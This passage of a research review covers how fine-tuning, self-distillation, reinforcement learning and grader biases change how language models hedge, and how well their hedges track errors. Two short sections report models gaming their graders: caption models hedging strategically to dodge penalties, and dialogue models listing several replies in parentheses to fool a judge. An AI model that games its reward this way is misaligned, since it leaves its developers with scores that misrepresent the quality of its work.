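For all four models, the most uncertain trace was right 1 to 8 points less often than a random trace for the same problem, so problem difficulty can't explain the gap. Trace length might explain some of it, since choosing the longest trace also lowered accuracy, and for the two distilled models it lowered accuracy more than choosing the most uncertain trace did.

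The labels are another weak point. Native speakers checked GPT-4o's labels for only two traces per language in French, Russian and Chinese, and for none in Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, where some of the most striking differences appeared. The labels also apply to whole steps, and a model can reconsider a step without using a hedge, so counting hedging words in the same traces could give a different result.

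## How fine-tuning changes hedging

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of problems or examples. It can change how often the model hedges, even when nobody intends this.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example responses by raising the probability of each next token, so the model picks up the examples' style along with their content. If the examples rarely contain "wait", the model learns to write it less often.

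In reinforcement learning on correct answers, the model writes several responses to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful responses more likely. In a simple version, each response's score is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the right attempts score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The reward doesn't depend on hedging, so hedging changes only as a side effect.

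Self-distillation uses two copies of one model. The student copy sees only the problem, while the teacher copy also sees a correct solution. The student writes a response, and at every position training moves its probabilities for the next token toward the teacher's. The quantity to minimize is

Σ KL(student ‖ teacher)

where the sum runs over the positions in the response. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. Suppose the student has just finished a correct step and gives "Wait" a probability of 30%. The teacher can compare the step with the solution and gives "Wait" only 2%. Training then lowers the student's 30%, although the student still can't know that the step is right.

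### Learning from a copy that has the solution

In their study of self-distillation, Kim and colleagues measured how much the two copies of the model disagree on different tokens. The divergence averaged 0.076 over common tokens, but it was about twice that for the most frequent form of "Wait" and almost seven times that for one form of "Hmm". Training therefore acts more strongly on hedges than on most words.

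Showing the model the full solution cut its markers from 182.5 to 8.8 per response and raised its share of correct answers from 30% to 98%. To find out what another copy would learn from such responses, the researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 correct ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned a separate copy on 800 correct responses that the model had written without seeing a solution. The table shows the model's accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

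| Benchmark | Before training | After unguided responses | After solution-guided responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Both training sets contained only correct answers, so bad examples can't explain the drop. Fine-tuning on a small set can't explain it alone either, since fine-tuning on the unguided responses did little harm.

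Full self-distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for text the student generated, also lowered this model's accuracy, by about 40% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Self-distillation lowered accuracy less when the teacher was given the solution without its reasoning trace. It lowered accuracy more when the researchers kept updating the teacher to resemble the student, probably because the two then reinforced each other's growing confidence.

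GPT-5.4 counted an average of 21.4 doubtful expressions per response before training, 24.4 after reinforcement learning and 9.2 after self-distillation. But in Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on, which makes it write a long trace, reinforcement learning reduced the number of hedging words while accuracy stayed largely stable. That model seems to have hedged more than it needed to before the training.

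### Why the same method helped in chemistry

Earlier research found that self-distillation shortened responses and raised accuracy on a set of chemistry questions. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with mathematics to the chemistry problems being less varied. The 2,400 chemistry questions cover only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are drawn from the same set. A model that has learned to calculate molecular weights has little need to express doubt when given another molecule.

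The mathematics training set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems come from competitions outside it. On an unfamiliar problem, the model can't predict which approach will work, so it needs to detect when one is failing.

Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it did worse than reinforcement learning. It hurt performance on problems outside the training set most when the training set was smallest.

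This is a better test than the comparison between chemistry and mathematics, which differ in many other ways. It also suggests that self-distillation may have made the chemistry model better at six kinds of question and worse at others. The chemistry test couldn't show such a decline because it included no new types of question.

### Fewer hedges or shorter reasoning?

The solution-guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000, so a model trained on the guided set learns to write much less as well as to hedge less. Either change could lower its accuracy. The guided responses may also skip steps, because a model given the solution can state a result without working it out. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to reduced hedging, but this experiment can't separate that effect from those of shorter reasoning or skipped steps.

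In their companion study of epistemic verbalization, Kim and colleagues removed the solution from the experiment. They instructed each model to proceed "without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps", then fine-tuned it on 800 of the resulting traces that reached correct answers. They tested it on AIME 2024's 30 problems, so the published percentages convert to whole numbers of problems.

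| Model | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, 32B | 24 (80.0%) | 13 (43.3%) |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 7B | 15 (50.0%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 (16.7%) | 3 (10.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 (16.7%) | 1 (3.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 (13.3%) | 2 (6.7%) |

The largest model solved 11 fewer problems after the training, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but a drop of two could easily be luck. All five models got worse, so the training probably lowered their accuracy.

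It is less clear that the missing doubt was the cause. An instruction to proceed directly probably also shortens traces, and the main text doesn't give their lengths. The model could solve all 800 training problems without expressing doubt, so they were probably easier than average. Training on short solutions to easy problems might hurt a model's performance on a hard competition even if the solutions contained hedging words. The experiment didn't include a comparison model trained on 800 ordinary traces, although such training did little harm to the 7B model in the self-distillation study.

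Another result from the self-distillation study suggests that adding hedging words is not enough to preserve accuracy. The researchers instructed the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible. Its responses then had 10.1 markers per 1,000 tokens, compared with 4.7 without the instruction and 14.0 when it was not given the solution. A student trained with this teacher still lost much of its accuracy. Most of the added hedges may not have reflected real uncertainty, because the teacher could see the solution. In a separate test, directly penalizing the ten markers also lowered accuracy, but it shortened the responses too.

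A cleaner test, which none of these experiments ran, would fine-tune one copy of a model on traces that express doubt and another on equally long traces, for the same problems, that express none.

Training models to express more doubt had mixed effects. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 800 examples full of "wait" and similar words. Three models improved on AIME 2024, one by a factor of 2.6, but others became much worse. The models that improved already gave "wait" and "alternatively" a reasonable probability where the examples used them. The others gave these words a very low probability, which may have made the habit of using them harder to learn.

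### More hedges with lower accuracy

Self-distillation can also increase hedging. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter et al., 2026) compares ordinary self-distillation with a version that also trains the student's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one.

The teacher gives some of its attention to the solution, which the student can't see, so the method drops the weights on the solution and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. If the teacher gives 50% of its attention to the solution, 30% to the problem and 20% to earlier steps, the student's target is 60% for the problem and 40% for earlier steps.

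The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four sets of competition problems. The markers are the same ten that Kim and colleagues used.

| Measure | Original model | Self-distillation | Self-distillation with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.8% | 42.4% | 50.8% |
| Change in markers per response | n/a | +70.9% | +4.4% |
| Markers per 1,000 tokens, right answers | not given | 16.4 | 12.1 |
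| Markers per 1,000 tokens, wrong answers | not given | 20.3 | 13.7 |

Here the version with fewer markers was more accurate, and in both trained versions wrong answers had a higher density of markers than right ones. The version trained with ordinary self-distillation used "wait" about twice as often as the version with attention, but used "check" less than half as often.

A difference in training setups may explain why the increase in hedging seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' results. Arib and colleagues turned thinking mode off for the student and on for the teacher. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B writes many more markers with thinking mode on. A student that learns from a teacher in this mode may therefore learn to hedge more, even if seeing the solution makes the teacher hedge less.

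Response length also complicates the comparison. During ordinary self-distillation, the student's responses grew from 1,100 to 6,100 tokens. Arib and colleagues limited responses to 16,384 tokens in the main test, which may have cut off some of the longer ones before the answer. When they raised the limit to about 38,000 tokens, the accuracy gap between the two trained versions shrank from 8.4 to 5.8 points.

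The marker counts cover only the 4B model. The drop in accuracy may also be specific to that size, since ordinary self-distillation raised average accuracy by 0.3 points at 1.7B and 1.9 points at 8B. The study shows that a model can express more doubt after training and still become less accurate. It doesn't show that removing hedges improves reasoning, because attention training changed more than the hedges.

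### Confidence after different kinds of training

Fine-tuning can also change a model's uncertainty without changing how much uncertainty its text expresses. Kim and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy, the spread of a model's probabilities for the next token. In the distilled DeepSeek model, reinforcement learning raised average entropy from 0.378 to 0.401, while self-distillation lowered it to 0.248. Self-distillation therefore made the model more certain of its words, even though its answers became less accurate. In Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, self-distillation left entropy almost unchanged, moving it from 0.100 to 0.099.

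Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared training methods more directly by training three versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mix of mathematics problems. The first version learned from a larger model's correct traces through supervised fine-tuning. The second was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The third was trained with on-policy distillation, which resembles self-distillation except that the teacher is a larger model rather than a copy of the same model that is given the solution.

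The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so a model counts as confident when a few tokens are much more likely than the rest. They measured confidence before the model began reasoning and tested whether it was higher on problems the model went on to solve. After the reasoning, they took one majority vote over all the model's answers to a problem and another over only the 10% with the highest confidence.

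| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Right, vote over all answers | Right, vote over most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, confidence at the start of a trace was usually higher on problems the model failed (AUROC below 0.5). By the end of the trace, confidence helped predict which answers were correct, and keeping only the most confident answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points. After on-policy distillation, by contrast, early confidence helped predict correctness, but later in the trace confidence became higher on wrong attempts than on right ones.

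The measure of confidence before reasoning uses only the first token of the response. A model that has learned to start every response with the same word could therefore score very differently without judging problems any better or worse. The tests also include two AIME sets of only 30 problems each, and all versions come from one small model.

Li and colleagues didn't count hedges, but their results could still matter for hedging, because in Kim and colleagues' distilled DeepSeek model the ten markers occurred where entropy was about 3.5 times the average. If other models also hedge where they are least certain, a late "maybe" could signal an error in a model trained with reinforcement learning but a right answer in one trained with on-policy distillation. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that a hedging threshold set for one model will still work after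 that model is trained further.

### Training a model to hedge accurately

Researchers can also train a model so that its hedges match its uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called faithful uncertainty tuning. The model answers each training question ten times. For each answer, a program counts how many of the other nine contradict it. If three do, the confidence in that answer is 6/9, or 67%.

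A fixed table, based on how people interpret hedging phrases, converts this number into a hedge. "Possible" covers 40% to 55%, "likely" covers 55% to 70%, and "certain" covers anything above 90%. Another model adds the hedge to the answer, and the original model is then trained on the hedged answers with supervised fine-tuning. This process doesn't use an answer key.

A faithfulness score like the one in *MetaFaith* measures success, and a model that always sounds sure gets about 0.5. Fine-tuning raised OLMo2 13B's score on questions about obscure facts from 0.52 to 0.78, while an instruction to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points on the three question sets tested.

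The hedges can sound strange. The table assigns "impossible" or "almost impossible" to confidence of up to 20%, and these made up 54% of the hedges on that question set. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model sometimes replied that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell directed it. When ten attempts give many different names, the model doesn't know the answer, but that is no reason to call any one name impossible, and "I don't know" would be clearer.

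A more serious limitation, which Eikema and colleagues acknowledge, is that this training matches hedges to the model's consistency rather than its accuracy, so the model can still be confidently wrong.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal differently in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They train a model to attach a confidence number to each sentence rather than to write hedges itself. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the response with hedges that match those numbers.

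The reward is higher when the numbers match the agreement among repeated answers. It also includes points for correct answers and for confidence that matches accuracy. The "metacognitive feedback" comes from asking the model to predict how faithful its own numbers are. For responses with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies that part of the score by

1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

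Suppose two responses both have an actual faithfulness of 0.8, and the model predicted 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The multipliers are then 1.99 and 1.64. Training reinforces both responses, but it reinforces the first more strongly because its prediction was more accurate.

The table gives averages over ten datasets. The faithfulness score is a revised version, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.52 and 0.78 above. The last column is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's internal confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

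| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | faithful uncertainty tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | reinforcement learning, no self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | faithful uncertainty tuning | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
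| Qwen3-8B | reinforcement learning, no self-prediction | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | with metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Metacognitive feedback gave the highest faithfulness for both models, and the score stayed almost the same after the rewriting step (0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen). Faithful uncertainty tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17 points, perhaps because the training used short factual questions while the tests included mathematics and other reasoning tasks.

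A model that gave every answer a confidence of 41% and got 41% right would have a Brier score of 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.24. Llama's 0.26 after metacognitive feedback is slightly worse. Because its faithfulness is high, its hedges would match its internal confidence well, but that confidence would still be a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Qwen's 0.19 is better than the 0.25 that the same calculation gives for its accuracy.

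### Hedges and errors before and after training

None of these studies measured how well ordinary hedges predict errors both before and after fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues counted markers before and after, but didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Arib and colleagues did separate them, but only after training. Wrong answers had 24% more markers per 1,000 tokens than right ones after ordinary self-distillation, and 13% more with attention training. Without the same figure for the original model, we can't tell whether training strengthened or weakened the link.

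The closest evidence comes from *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, in which Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write an artificial hedge, an "uncertain" marker, whenever its reasoning on a factual question seemed unreliable. Another program can then respond to the marker, for example by looking up evidence.

They used reinforcement learning with four rewards. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earns 0 with the marker and −2 without it. The marker thus costs 1.5 points when the answer is right and saves 2 when it is wrong. If q is the chance of an error, using it pays when

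2q > 1.5(1 − q)

which means when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. The rewards therefore encourage a warning only when an error is fairly likely, and a user who wanted earlier warnings would need different values.

Averaged over six datasets, the share of wrong answers with the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% after training, and accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. A change in formatting complicates both comparisons. Only 58.9% of responses ended with the required answer line before training, compared with 99.9% afterward. If the program marked every response without that line as wrong, the original model was right in about 30% of the responses that had one, so the gain in accuracy may come entirely from better formatting. Missing answer lines would also make up about half of the original model's errors, and the marker was not meant to flag those.

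The rise to 58.7% also doesn't show by itself that the marker became a better warning, because the model may have used it more often on right answers too. If the share of right answers with the marker had risen from 10% to 31%, the AUROC would have been 0.64 both before and after training.

A separate comparison by Guo and colleagues does include false alarms. When instructed to use the marker, the untrained model flagged 44% of its wrong answers, and 96% of the answers it flagged were wrong. After training, it flagged 88% of its wrong answers, and 80% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Combined with the share of wrong answers in each case, these figures give an AUROC of about 0.70 before training and 0.82 after.

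This looks like a real improvement, but the trained system seems to include a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to select which markers to act on. Some of the gain may come from the probe rather than the marker. The baseline is also uncertain, because in another test in the paper, only 54% of the answers flagged before training were wrong.

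## What happens when a grader penalizes hedges

During training, a program often scores a model's responses in place of a person. The program may be an LLM judge or a reward model, which is usually trained on human preferences. Critics fear that graders penalize hedges, so training reduces hedging but leaves the errors, and users can then infer less about those errors from the wording. There is much better evidence that graders penalize hedges than that the wording becomes less informative.

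### How LLM judges treat hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark of 2,000 answers to factual questions and 823 pairs of responses to instructions. The researchers knew which answers were right. They had GPT-4o add a hedge such as "I'm not sure" or a booster such as "very confidently" without changing the content, and people checked the edits.

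For the factual questions, the judge also received a reference answer, so it did not need to use the hedge as evidence. The table shows how five judges graded GPT-4's answers.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, no hedge | Right answers accepted, hedge added | Wrong answers rejected, no hedge | Wrong answers rejected, hedge added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
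| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Four of the five judges rejected more answers, both right and wrong, when the answers contained a hedge. This made the judges look better at catching wrong answers. With hedges added, GPT-4o correctly rejected about 10 more of the 156 wrong answers but mistakenly rejected about 160 more of the 844 right ones. The fifth judge, GPT-4 Turbo, slightly favored hedged answers.

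The size of the effect also depended on the text. On right answers from a second system, hedges lowered GPT-4o's score by only 6.6 points instead of 19. Some of the added hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but...", were so strong that a judge could take them as refusals to answer, which would explain part of the drop.

In the other half of EMBER, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair. When only the correct response had a hedge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. When both responses had one, no judge's accuracy changed by more than 3.7 points.

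Hedged answers tend to be wrong more often than others, so a judge without a reference answer has some reason to distrust them. A judge that has learned this pattern would do worse on EMBER than in ordinary use, because EMBER's hedges were unrelated to correctness.

Even so, the bias can reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3 70B chose the responses of a stronger GPT model over those of a weaker one 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's responses, that fell to 22.8%. A developer who uses such a judge to choose between models has a reason to train hedges away.

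Human judges showed no such bias. Nine people graded different versions of 100 factual answers, and the graders' accuracy was 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them. The sample is too small to rule out a bias of a few points, but an effect as large as GPT-4o's would have been visible. The graders also had the reference answers. People whose preferences train a reward model may not have them, and readers without reference answers tend to rely more on confident wording.

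All five judges date from 2024 or earlier. The bias was much weaker in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one, so current judges may be less affected.

### How reward models treat them

Reward models matter more for training, because their scores directly determine which responses a model learns to repeat. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer had a direct version ("The answer is...") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...").

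With r for the score, C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, they argue that a good reward model should satisfy

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

A hedge should thus lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. The table shows how often each model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer, as a simple average over four question sets. It also shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the right answer had a hedge and the wrong one did not. "After" means after a correction that Fein and colleagues propose.

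| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer, before | Prefers hedged wrong answer, after | Accuracy lost, before | Accuracy lost, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 | −3.6 |

Before the correction, the five models usually rated a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which rated the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. Hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. DeBERTa, an older model, had the weakest bias, but its accuracy on school mathematics was also close to chance.

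A reward model that ranks a wrong answer above the right one can't be expected to favor hedging on the wrong answer. Fein and colleagues therefore separated the questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first from those on which it didn't. The three Skywork models preferred the direct version of the right answer to the hedged one in 91% to 100% of cases in the first group and 79% to 100% in the second, so their preference for direct wording depended little on whether they ranked the right answer first.

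The correction works on the numbers inside the reward model. Before a reward model computes a score, it turns the response into a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents hedging. For any new response with list h, they replace h with

h − α(p · h)p

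where α is the strength of the correction. If p were (1, 0) and h were (3, 4), full strength (α = 1) would leave (0, 4), so the part of the list that represents hedging could no longer affect the score.

The correction nearly eliminated the accuracy loss, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. When the original and corrected models disagreed on that test, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected model's choices as more uncertain. The correction therefore also affected choices among more varied responses, but this doesn't show that the more uncertain responses were better.

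The correction works better at half strength for some reward models. In a related test, Fein and colleagues labeled answers as low, medium or high confidence and measured how well the label each reward model preferred correlated with whether the answer was correct. At full strength, the correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI's model. At half strength, AllenAI's correlation rose to 0.33 and Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at 0.35.

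The correction and the main test used the same hedging sentence, so the numbers may differ for a single "might" or "probably". Fein and colleagues measured how strongly these reward models penalize hedges, but they didn't train a language model with any of the reward models to measure how much the penalty would change its hedging.

### A direct penalty on ten words

Kim and colleagues tested what such pressure does in their study of self-distillation. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, with two right attempts out of eight, each word in a right attempt receives a signal of +0.75 and each word in a wrong one −0.25. Kim and colleagues replaced this signal, A, for each of their ten markers with

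min(A, −0.5)

In the example, every "wait" would receive −0.5, instead of +0.75 in a right attempt and −0.25 in a wrong one. If all eight attempts were right, the ordinary signal would be zero for every word, but each marker would still receive −0.5.

The researchers trained one model this way, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its responses became shorter and less accurate, though they give the results only in a chart. The drop was smaller than the one after self-distillation, possibly because the model could still express doubt in words that weren't on the list.

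This is better evidence of cause and effect than the self-distillation results, because the model learned from its own attempts rather than from a teacher that had seen the solution. But the penalty covered more than hedging. The words "check", "actually" and "alternatively" often begin a verification, a correction or a new approach, so a model that learns to avoid them may verify less and give up on other approaches sooner, whether or not it expresses less doubt. A comparison run with the same penalty on ten equally common neutral words would show how much of the damage comes from suppressing common words in general.

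The penalty was also more precise than a typical grader's. It applied to exactly the tokens that were markers, about 1.4% of the tokens in this model's responses to a set of hard problems. A reward model gives one score to a whole response, so any penalty it gives hedges is combined with everything else that affects the score.

Kim and colleagues' experiment also differs from the tests of graders because most of its text is reasoning, while EMBER and Fein and colleagues examined hedges in answers. Deleting "wait, is that correct?" from a reasoning trace can make the answer wrong, because the model bases its next steps on what it has written, whereas deleting "I think" from a finished answer can't. Rewarding or penalizing the wording of a trace can also make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

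### When hedging pleases the grader

A grader should penalize some hedges. Suppose it deducts points for every false statement about a photograph. A model that can't tell whether a car is blue or green could write "a blue or possibly green car" and avoid the deduction, even if the color is obvious to anyone who looks.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a training system for image captions that is designed to prevent this. Gemini 3 Pro compares the model's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. It is instructed to count a hedge as an error when the image clearly shows the answer, but to accept the hedge when the image is ambiguous.

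A second rule just counts hedges. It multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 × max(0, n − f))

where n is the number of hedges and f is a free allowance of one per 90 words. Each hedge above the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, and five of them multiply it by 0.607. A caption of 270 words with eight hedges is five over its allowance, so a reward of 0.80 would fall to 0.49.

Unlike Gemini's instructions, this rule applies regardless of the image, so a caption for a blurry photograph could lose reward for justified hedges. The list of hedges also includes "about" and "around", so unless the program handles context, it would count the "around" in "chairs around a table" as a hedge.

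The rule reduced hedging. Hedges made up 1.75% of the words in captions from a model trained without the rule, and 0.89% from a model trained with it. In a 250-word caption, that is about four hedges without the rule and two with it. The rule also allows two hedges without penalty at that length, so the model trained with it hedged roughly as often as it could without losing reward.

The number of errors hardly changed. On 160 test images, captions averaged 1.60 false claims and 0.76 missing facts without the rule, and 1.52 and 0.80 with it. On another 3,000 images, the model made 0.52 more errors per caption than Gemini without the rule and 0.68 more with it. These differences may be due to chance, but they fit the concern that errors remain when hedges disappear. They don't show that users lost useful warnings, since many of the missing hedges may have been about clearly visible details.

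A model penalized for hedging can also leave out a doubtful detail. *ClaimDiff-RL* compares its method with a simpler one, in which a judge told to penalize strategic hedging gives each caption a single overall score. Models trained with the simpler method made fewer false claims, but their captions became much shorter and omitted more facts. The two methods differ in several ways, so the hedging instruction may have had little to do with this.

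Models can cover several possibilities without hedging words. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained to predict what a person would say next, with a small Qwen model as the judge. Some learned to put several possible replies in parentheses. A filter and a reward based on length stopped some of the tricks, but the length reward led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers didn't use as the judge in training because of its cost and usage limits. A stronger judge may therefore reduce the need for a separate penalty.

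### Do the remaining hedges still mark errors?

If a penalty removes half of a model's hedges and none of its errors, the remaining hedges may or may not be worse at predicting errors, depending on which ones were removed. The table uses the invented model from earlier, which gives 1,000 answers, gets 300 wrong, and hedges 260. In the lower three rows, a penalty has cut the number of hedged answers to 130 without changing the answers themselves.

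| Hedges removed | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge | Wrong among hedged | Wrong among unhedged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 140 | 46% | 24% | 0.60 |
| Half, at random | 60 | 70 | 46% | 28% | 0.55 |
| Mostly from right answers | 105 | 25 | 81% | 22% | 0.66 |
| Mostly from wrong answers | 39 | 91 | 30% | 30% | 0.50 |

If the penalty removes hedges at random, a remaining hedge is still as strong a sign of error as before, but the absence of hedges is a slightly weaker sign that the answer is right. If the penalty mainly removes needless hedges, hedging becomes a better predictor of errors. If it mainly removes hedges from wrong answers, hedging can become useless as a predictor. Counting hedges before and after training can't distinguish these cases.

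The main results of Kim and colleagues cover accuracy, length and the number of markers, and the test of the penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* covers hedging rates and errors. Neither study tests whether the remaining hedges occur where the model is wrong. Sadi and colleagues found that 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, but they studied finished models and had no earlier versions to compare them with, so their finding doesn't settle the question either.

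The grader's design probably has a large effect on which hedges a model keeps after training. The Skywork reward models penalized hedges almost regardless of whether they could recognize the right answer, so training with them would give a model little reason to keep the useful ones. In the captioning system, Gemini is instructed to penalize only hedges about things that are clearly visible. If it follows that instruction reliably, training should remove the needless hedges first.

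### Rewarding accurate confidence

Removing the penalty on hedges would not by itself teach a model when to hedge. Many reasoning models learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however sure they sound. The reply "I don't know" gets 0, so any guess that has a chance of being right does better on average. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, for example, averages 0.05.

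Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a term for confidence. The model reasons, answers, analyzes its own uncertainty and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (q − a)²

The squared term is the Brier score. A right answer with 100% confidence earns 1 and a wrong one with 100% confidence earns −1. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

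p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so honesty gets the highest average reward. The remaining term, p², is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.09 when it states 30% and −0.33 when it states 95%. A reward for correctness alone averages 0.30 in both cases.

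The reward needs both the point for correct answers and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model that honestly reports 30% confidence would average −0.21, while one that deliberately answers wrong with 0% confidence would get 0, a perfect score. Adding the point for correct answers raises the honest model's average to 0.09 and leaves the deliberate error at 0. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another common measure, brings the problem back even when correct answers earn a point, because the honest model would then average about −0.31.

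Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. The table shows results on the same kind of question (HotpotQA) and averages over six other question sets. Calibration error is the ten-band measure described earlier. The "separate classifier" is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

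| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

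After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence predicted its errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Its calibration error of 0.37 is exactly what a model with 63% accuracy would get by stating 100% every time, and the 0.46 on the other question sets fits the same pattern. This is close to what critics fear will happen to hedges, but the training removed little information, because the model's confidence was barely better than guessing before this training.

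Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and made stated confidence informative on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the written analysis of uncertainty. When the researchers told the model trained with the Brier term to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they told the model trained on correctness alone to write the analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

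The method did less well in mathematics. Accuracy was almost the same with and without the Brier term (72.7% and 72.9%), and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, but the AUROC of 0.67 was below the separate classifier's 0.78. Training the model first on example analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 raised the AUROC to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Even the best calibration error on unfamiliar questions, 0.18, is large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several conflicting answers to the same question, the stated confidences sometimes added up to more than 100%, although at most one answer could be right.

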